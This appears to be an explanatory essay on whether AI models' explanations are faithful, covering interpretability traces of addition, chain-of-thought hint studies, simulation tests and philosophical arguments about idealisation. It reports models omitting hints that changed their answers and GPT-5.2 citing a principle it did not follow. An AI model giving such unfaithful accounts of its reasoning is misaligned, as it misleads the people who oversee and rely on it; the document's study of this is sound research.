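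To get the trace, Lindsey and colleagues built a second network that approximately reproduces the model's activity with 30 million features. Many of these stand for something a person can name, such as adding a number that ends in 9. They drew graphs of how the features influence one another, then tested parts of the graphs by changing features in the original model. The feature for 6 + 9, for example, also helps the model to date academic citations. In one citation the volume number is 36, and adding it to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When they swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. So the feature affects the last digit, but this swap can't show whether it also affects the carry, because both sums carry a 1. They get satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

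Other language models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models use the clock method that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), separate parts of a model handle the ones, tens and hundreds digits, much as in the school method, but some other part probably handles the carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) showed that carries can be read from a Llama model's internal activity, which doesn't prove that the model uses them. *MIB* (2025) tested whether a Llama model uses carries by moving internal values from one sum to another. At first the model seemed to store a carry, but in those pairs of sums the answer's tens digit changed whenever the carry did, so the result could have reflected either. With randomly chosen pairs, the test failed completely.

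### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To measure how often these steps leave out something important, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice and add a hint that points to one of the answers the second time. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

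Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when Anthropic ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models with public weights, most of them newer. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Hints given in words changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

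These figures rely on another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
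| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags on the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Whether that counts as faithful is partly a matter of definition. The wording of the hints also seems to matter. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models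 and found that their reasoning was more likely to mention that the answer followed a user's preference when the prompt stated the preference explicitly. No single rate describes how faithful these models are, but all the studies found many omissions.

People who read only the final reply learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. Young thinks the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that many replies were too short to mention a hint, because the models had been told to select one answer.

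### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Leaving out a hint is a serious fault, but such an explanation may still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how useful explanations are with a simulation test in which language models took the place of people. A model received a description of a patient, for instance, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

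score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, accuracy has risen by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the explanation scores 30%. The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37% on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it followed a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, and someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that the model followed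 it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt what models report about themselves:

- they have no access to the processes that produce their outputs
- a request for an explanation may change the decision
- they tend to please the user or make things up

In tests by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of self-knowledge, but that conclusion may be too strong. A model that associates age with heart disease may draw on that association both when it decides and when it explains, without observing itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can be trained to describe their internal workings, and whether a model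 is better than other models at describing its own.

The score would be of little use for the sum, because anyone who can add can already predict nearly all of the model's answers, whichever method they believe it uses. Similarly, a simulation test can't distinguish the clock network from the pizza network.

### Explaining pictures

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* gives some support to the second reason, that a request for an explanation may change the decision. It gave four models a few labelled pictures, of flowers or pets for example, and asked them to classify a new one. The models were right 93.8% of the time when they gave only a label, and 90.1% of the time when they also had to justify the label with axioms in a formal logic.

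Most of the fall in accuracy came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which went from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three lost less than a point on average, and one of them improved slightly. Explaining in ordinary words hardly reduced accuracy. The results suggest that an unfamiliar format can make a model worse at the task, but they don't support a general rule that explaining makes models less accurate.

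Another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The formal ones scored 4.94 for conciseness but only 2.31 for covering the important things in the picture. Explanations could also be wrong when the label was right. For example, a model might name the correct flower but miscount its petals.

The grader compared each explanation with the picture and did not look at the model's computation. A description of a flower's petals could therefore get full marks even if the model had recognised the flower by its leaves.

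### Why a plausible explanation satisfies people

The organisational theorist Karl Weick studied how people make sense of surprising events at work. He held that people look for an account good enough to let them get on with what they are doing, so they put plausibility before accuracy. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies his theory to explanations of machine learning and infers that people who have a plausible explanation of a model's output won't be inclined to look for the accurate one.

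The explanation about carrying meets this standard very well. It is brief, each step is correct arithmetic, and readers recognise it from school. Someone checking a bill would have no reason to ask for more.

Weick's theory has six other parts, and several help explain why people accept a wrong account. People prefer explanations that fit their existing beliefs and show them in a good light. They build their understanding around a few details that stand out. They also make sense of things by looking back on what they have already thought, so Kaur and colleagues expect an explanation to do harm if it arrives before people have formed their own view. The researchers suggest, for example, that everyone on a medical team should review a diagnosis separately before discussing it, and that software should show similar patients who received a different diagnosis. They base these proposals on a theory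 of organisations and illustrate them with invented scenarios, not experiments. The third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gives some support to the point about timing, since a visible price formula did no harm when people had first made their own estimates.

People also overrate their understanding, as Keil found with helicopters and bicycles. He and Leonid Rozenblit called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, and then to write out how the devices work. People gave themselves lower ratings after trying to write the explanations. A reader who feels she now knows how the model adds could test herself similarly by writing down what the model would do if one of its steps went wrong.

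Users' approval is therefore a poor test of an explanation's accuracy. A developer who tries several kinds of explanation and keeps the one that users rate highest will tend to select the most persuasive kind, whether or not it is true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's faults, such as a reliance on accidental patterns in its data. Users who never see the model's internals can't check explanations against them, so their ratings can't correct for this.

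### Whether an explanation has to be true

Critics of post-hoc explanations argue that an explanation that departs from the model can only mislead people about it. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) calls this the rationalisation objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. His main example is LIME, which explains one output of a black-box model by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for similar inputs. Critics object that this sum works nothing like the model and sometimes gives a different output.

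Suppose LIME finds that for one loan applicant and others very like her, the estimated chance of default is about

0.40 − 0.02 × extra income in thousands of dollars

The network contains no such formula, but the applicant learns from the formula that a higher income would help, and that $5,000 more would lower the estimate to about 0.30. The formula can't hold for everyone, since it gives a chance of −0.10 if the applicant's income is $25,000 higher.

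Fleisher replies to the critics that scientists also use models that they know to be false in some respects, and that philosophers widely agree that people can gain a high degree of understanding from them. Such deliberate falsehoods are called idealisations. A standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of a gas:

PV = nRT

Here *n* is the amount of gas and *R* is a constant. The law treats molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract one another. In 24 litres of air at normal pressure, the molecules take up well under a tenth of a litre, so ignoring their size makes hardly any difference. If somebody squeezes the same air into a twentieth of a litre, the real pressure is roughly double what the law gives. The idealisation is useful because physicists know what it leaves out and when that starts to matter.

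Fleisher concludes that an explanation of a black box does not have to agree perfectly with the model or use a similar method of computation. He seems right that explanations should not have to be strictly true. That requirement would rule out even the traced account of how a language model adds 36 and 59, because Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand, left out many weak influences, and worked with an imperfect copy of the model.

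But this defence doesn't cover every false explanation. Physicists have checked the gas law against gases, and LIME fits its formula to the network's own outputs. The model's story about carrying has no such connection to what it describes, so it would fit the model only by luck.

### When the story about carrying would be harmless

If someone asks the model why 36 + 59 is 95, carrying is a good answer because it explains the arithmetic. The explanation is also harmless if they only want to predict the model's output for 47 + 38, since carrying and the model's actual method both give 85. It is misleading if they are asking about the model's mistakes or about changes to the model.

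| Question | If the model carries | If it combines an estimate with a last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What is the output for 36 + 59? | 95 | 95 |
| Which sums could come out wrong by ten? | Those with a carry, if the model drops the 1 | Any sum, if the estimate is poor |
| What happens to 36 + 59 if an engineer replaces the step for 6 + 9 with one for 1 + 1? | 82 | 92 |

In the last row, a model that carries would get 2 for the ones, carry nothing, and add 3 and 5 to get 8 tens. A model that estimates would still get a total of about 92 and now select a number ending in 2.

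The story would be a harmless simplification if the model had an internal carry signal, one that appeared when the last digits added up to ten or more and raised the tens digit by one. Even if the model computed that signal in a very odd way, leaving this out would be like leaving out the size of the molecules. *MIB* looked for such a signal in a Llama model and did not find it, and none appears in the trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Haiku, the story is wrong about what an engineer would want to know.

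A better simplification is that the model estimates the total, works out the last digit separately, and combines the two. This also leaves out nearly everything in the researchers' graph, but it answers all three questions in the table correctly.

Both accounts fit into one sentence and yield the same sums, so conciseness gives no reason to prefer the accurate one. If anything, the false one is easier to understand, because readers already know the word "carry". Someone who wants to know how the model works therefore has to check separately whether a short explanation is faithful to the model.

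Some checks need only the model's outputs. The hospital could change a detail that the explanation of a dose doesn't mention, such as the patient's sex, and see whether the dose changes. Researchers exposed the unmentioned hints and GPT-5.2's supposed principle this way. This method would not have exposed the false explanation about carrying, because the model gets such sums right. Researchers had to look inside the model to find that, and doing so takes far more work and often fails. If the hospital only wants to know whether the dose is correct, it can ask a pharmacist instead of testing the explanation.
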